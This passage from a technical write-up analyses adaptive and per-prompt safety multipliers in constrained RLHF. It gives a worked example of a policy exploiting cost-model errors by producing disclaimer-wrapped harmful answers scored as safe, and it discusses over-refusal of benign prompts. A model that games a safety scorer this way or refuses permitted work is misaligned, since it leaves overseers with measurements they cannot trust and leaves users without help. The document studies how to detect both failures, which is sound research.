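Interpolating between the last two fixed weights gives an accuracy of about 42% at 1,643 tokens, so the adaptive multiplier is about 5 points better at equal length. The comparison covers only three fixed weights, but the gap is large.

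Group normalization may explain part of it. If every response in a group is correct, the responses differ only in length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on length. A weight of 0.001 then has the same effect as a weight of 0.3. An adaptive multiplier can fall to exactly zero, which removes the effect. Per-prompt safety multipliers would have the same problem on prompts where all the responses earn equal reward, so very small multipliers should probably be rounded down to zero.

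At a budget of 1,500 tokens, accuracy stayed between 47.6% and 48.3% and length between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens when the multiplier's step size changed from 0.001 to 0.01. This stability is plausible because token counts are exact and the single multiplier is updated using every response in the batch. A safety multiplier instead depends on a learned score, and a per-prompt multiplier depends on only a few responses.

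Clipping also affects stability. When Liu and colleagues removed it and penalized length even below the budget, a Qwen math model's training accuracy fell from 40% to 8% and its responses shrank to fewer than 10 tokens. The model later recovered to almost the same final accuracy as with clipping (37.2% in both cases), so a developer who checked only the final checkpoint would have missed the collapse.

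### A 20-step multiplier trace

Du and colleagues started from a model trained with a fixed weight of 2 and then let the multiplier adapt for 20 steps. The multiplier rose while the cost was above the limit and fell once the cost dropped below it, as it should, but 20 steps are too few to tell whether it would have settled or kept cycling.

The final scores raise more doubts. The table converts their harmlessness scores to average costs, so lower is safer.

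| Run | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, limit 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| Adaptive, limit 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| Adaptive, limit 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| Adaptive, limit 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |
| Fixed weight of 3 | −10.60 | 0.14 |

Changing the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the average reward by almost 6 points. Under the Safe RLHF update rule, with a multiplier near 2, that change would alter the multiplier by at most about 10% over 20 steps. Much of the reward difference is therefore probably noise between runs. The cost model used to train the policy also differs from the one used to evaluate it, so we can infer little about costs on one scale from a limit on the other.

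In the printed tables, the fixed weight of 3 beats the recommended adaptive setting (a limit of 1.495) on both measures. This contradicts the paper's text, which reports a clear gain from adapting the multiplier. The tables may come from different setups, or one may contain an error. Until the discrepancy is explained, this run is weak evidence for adaptive multipliers.

### Checks for a per-prompt run

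The following checks are practical suggestions with rough cut-offs. They all need fresh responses, because the samples that updated a multiplier share its errors.

The first thing to check is the distribution of multipliers over time, plotted as the 10th, 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles separately for benign and hazardous prompts. Multipliers on benign prompts should stay near zero, while those on hazardous prompts should rise and level off. If both groups rise together, the limit may be too strict or sampling noise may be pushing multipliers up. More responses per update or a smaller step size should help with the noise. If the percentiles oscillate, a lower multiplier learning rate or a quadratic penalty can help. Multipliers for different prompts can also oscillate at different times and leave the percentiles flat, so about 50 prompts should be tracked individually as well. A multiplier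 network that gives nearly the same output for every prompt is acting as a global multiplier but using more compute.

The share of prompts whose multipliers are at the cap should be small and stop growing. If it keeps growing, the next step is to run the earlier checks for infeasible prompts, starting with the written refusals. If the refusals meet the limit, the policy needs more training or the cap is too low. If they don't, a higher cap would make things worse.

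Correlation with fresh cost estimates is easy to misread. In a converged run, a hazardous prompt has a positive multiplier and a cost exactly at its limit, so a high multiplier needn't go with a high current cost. A better comparison is with the cost of the model's responses before training, which should correlate positively with the multipliers. For the current policy, sort prompts as follows:

| | Cost above the limit | Cost at the limit | Cost well below the limit |
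|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier near zero | Missed hazard | Borderline | Healthy |
| Multiplier clearly positive | Still learning, or infeasible | Healthy | Penalized too much |

With 32 responses per prompt and a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of the mean is 0.7, so an excess below about 1.4 (two standard errors) is hard to distinguish from noise. If the run misses hazards on some prompts, the remedy is to sample those prompts more often. If it penalizes many prompts too much, the causes to check are spillover in the multiplier network and multipliers that fall too slowly.

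Violations on held-out prompts show whether the policy learned a general behavior. LACONIC's model with a training budget of 1,000 tokens averaged 1,643 tokens in testing, ranging from 1,049 on one benchmark to 2,665 on another, though the test also allowed much longer responses than training did. If a safety run meets its limits in training but not on new prompts, the training set needs more varied hazardous prompts, and raising the multipliers is unlikely to help.

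The final check is the number of refusals on benign prompts, including ones with alarming words. If refusals rise and those prompts' multipliers are positive, the likely causes are false alarms from the cost model or noise. If the multipliers are zero, training on hazardous prompts has probably increased refusals on benign ones through the policy's shared weights. The remedy in that case is to add benign prompts that resemble the hazardous ones, or to put a separate limit on refusals.

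Published evaluations often can't reveal this failure. CS-RLHF's 2025 result on XSTest combines answers to benign prompts with refusals of harmful ones, so anywhere from none to all of its 34 errors could be unnecessary refusals.

### How errors in the cost model grow

When the cost model wrongly gives a response a high score, a fixed penalty reduces that response's reward by the same amount throughout training. Dual ascent also raises the multiplier, so the penalty keeps growing until the policy produces a response with a lower cost score. That response may be a refusal if the prompt is benign, or, if the prompt is hazardous, a harmful answer in a form that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

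Suppose a hazardous prompt has three possible responses. The plain harmful answer has reward 2 and cost 1. A refusal has reward 0 and cost −1. A harmful answer that opens with a disclaimer has reward 1.5, and the cost model wrongly gives it −2. The reference model produces the disguised answer only 2% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two. With $\beta=1$, the best policies under different limits are:

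| Limit on measured cost | Multiplier | Plain harmful answer | Disguised harmful answer | Refusal | Harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86% | 2% | 12% | 88% |
| 0 | 0.72 | 56% | 12% | 32% | 68% |
| −1 | 1.46 | 18% | 36% | 46% | 54% |
| −1.5 | 2.12 | 4% | 58% | 38% | 62% |

Tightening the limit from −1 to −1.5 lowers the measured cost but makes the actual behavior worse. A rectified cost reduces this problem because it gives the disguised answer no extra credit for scoring below a refusal. The disguised answer's share then can't exceed about 15%, however large the weight.

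LACONIC's collapse is a real example of a policy satisfying a cost in an unwanted way, and the cost in that case was exact. The adaptive runs of Du and colleagues may be another example. When they tightened the limit from 1.6 to 1.4, the average reward fell by 14 points, but averages can't show whether the model was refusing too much or writing poor text. Neither case directly measures exploitation of errors in a safety cost model.

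To catch exploitation, a developer needs a judge that didn't supply the training signal. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4 is more independent than a second cost model trained on the same labels, but it may not separate safety from helpfulness. In the GPT-4 evaluation by Du and colleagues, safer models also tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. They suggest this is because the test questions were safety-sensitive. Helpfulness is therefore better measured on ordinary requests.

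Human labels are most useful where they can expose the cost model's mistakes. People could label responses to the 100 prompts with the highest multipliers, responses to 100 random prompts, and cases where the judge and the cost model disagree. A prompt's multiplier keeps rising when its cost score is wrongly high and the policy can't lower it, so the first group may reveal such errors. The random sample is still necessary because a disguised harmful answer can get a low cost score, which leaves the prompt's multiplier low.

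### A fair comparison

A useful experiment would compare four methods on the same model, prompts and scoring models:

1. A tuned global multiplier on the signed average cost. The small calibration set of Chittepu and colleagues offers a cheap way to choose its starting value.
2. A single weight on the rectified cost, as in RePO.
3. One multiplier per category, also on the rectified cost.
4. A network that outputs a multiplier for each prompt, again on the rectified cost.

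Using the same rectified cost in the last three methods separates the benefit of rectification from the benefit of additional multipliers. Every method should get the same number of tuning runs and the same total number of generated responses, counting those used to estimate multipliers. Otherwise, a per-prompt method could do better just by sampling more.

Safety comparisons also need to hold helpfulness equal across methods. One way is to train each method at three or more limits, plot violations against helpfulness on ordinary prompts, and compare violations at the same helpfulness. The main measure could be the share of held-out hazardous prompts on which a method exceeds the limit, with results for the worst category and refusals of benign prompts reported separately.

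Five seeds per setting is a reasonable minimum. If the standard deviation across seeds is 2 percentage points, five seeds per method can reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more. Testing four methods at three limits with five seeds each takes 60 runs, so it is sensible to start with a small model.

Another control would test the multiplier network directly by training twice more with its final multipliers frozen. One run would keep each prompt's own multiplier, and the other would shuffle the multipliers among prompts in the same category. If the two runs perform equally well, matching weights to individual prompts isn't helping.

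| Result at equal helpfulness | Method it favors |
|---|---|
| All four have similar violation rates | Tuned global multiplier |
| Rectification reduces violations, and separate multipliers add nothing | Rectified cost with one weight |
| Category multipliers improve the worst categories, and the network adds nothing | Category multipliers |
| The network reduces violations within categories, and shuffling removes the gain | Per-prompt network |

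A developer should confirm any gain with human labels before accepting the extra complexity. If the network improves results according to the training cost model but not according to people, it has probably made the policy better at exploiting that model's errors.
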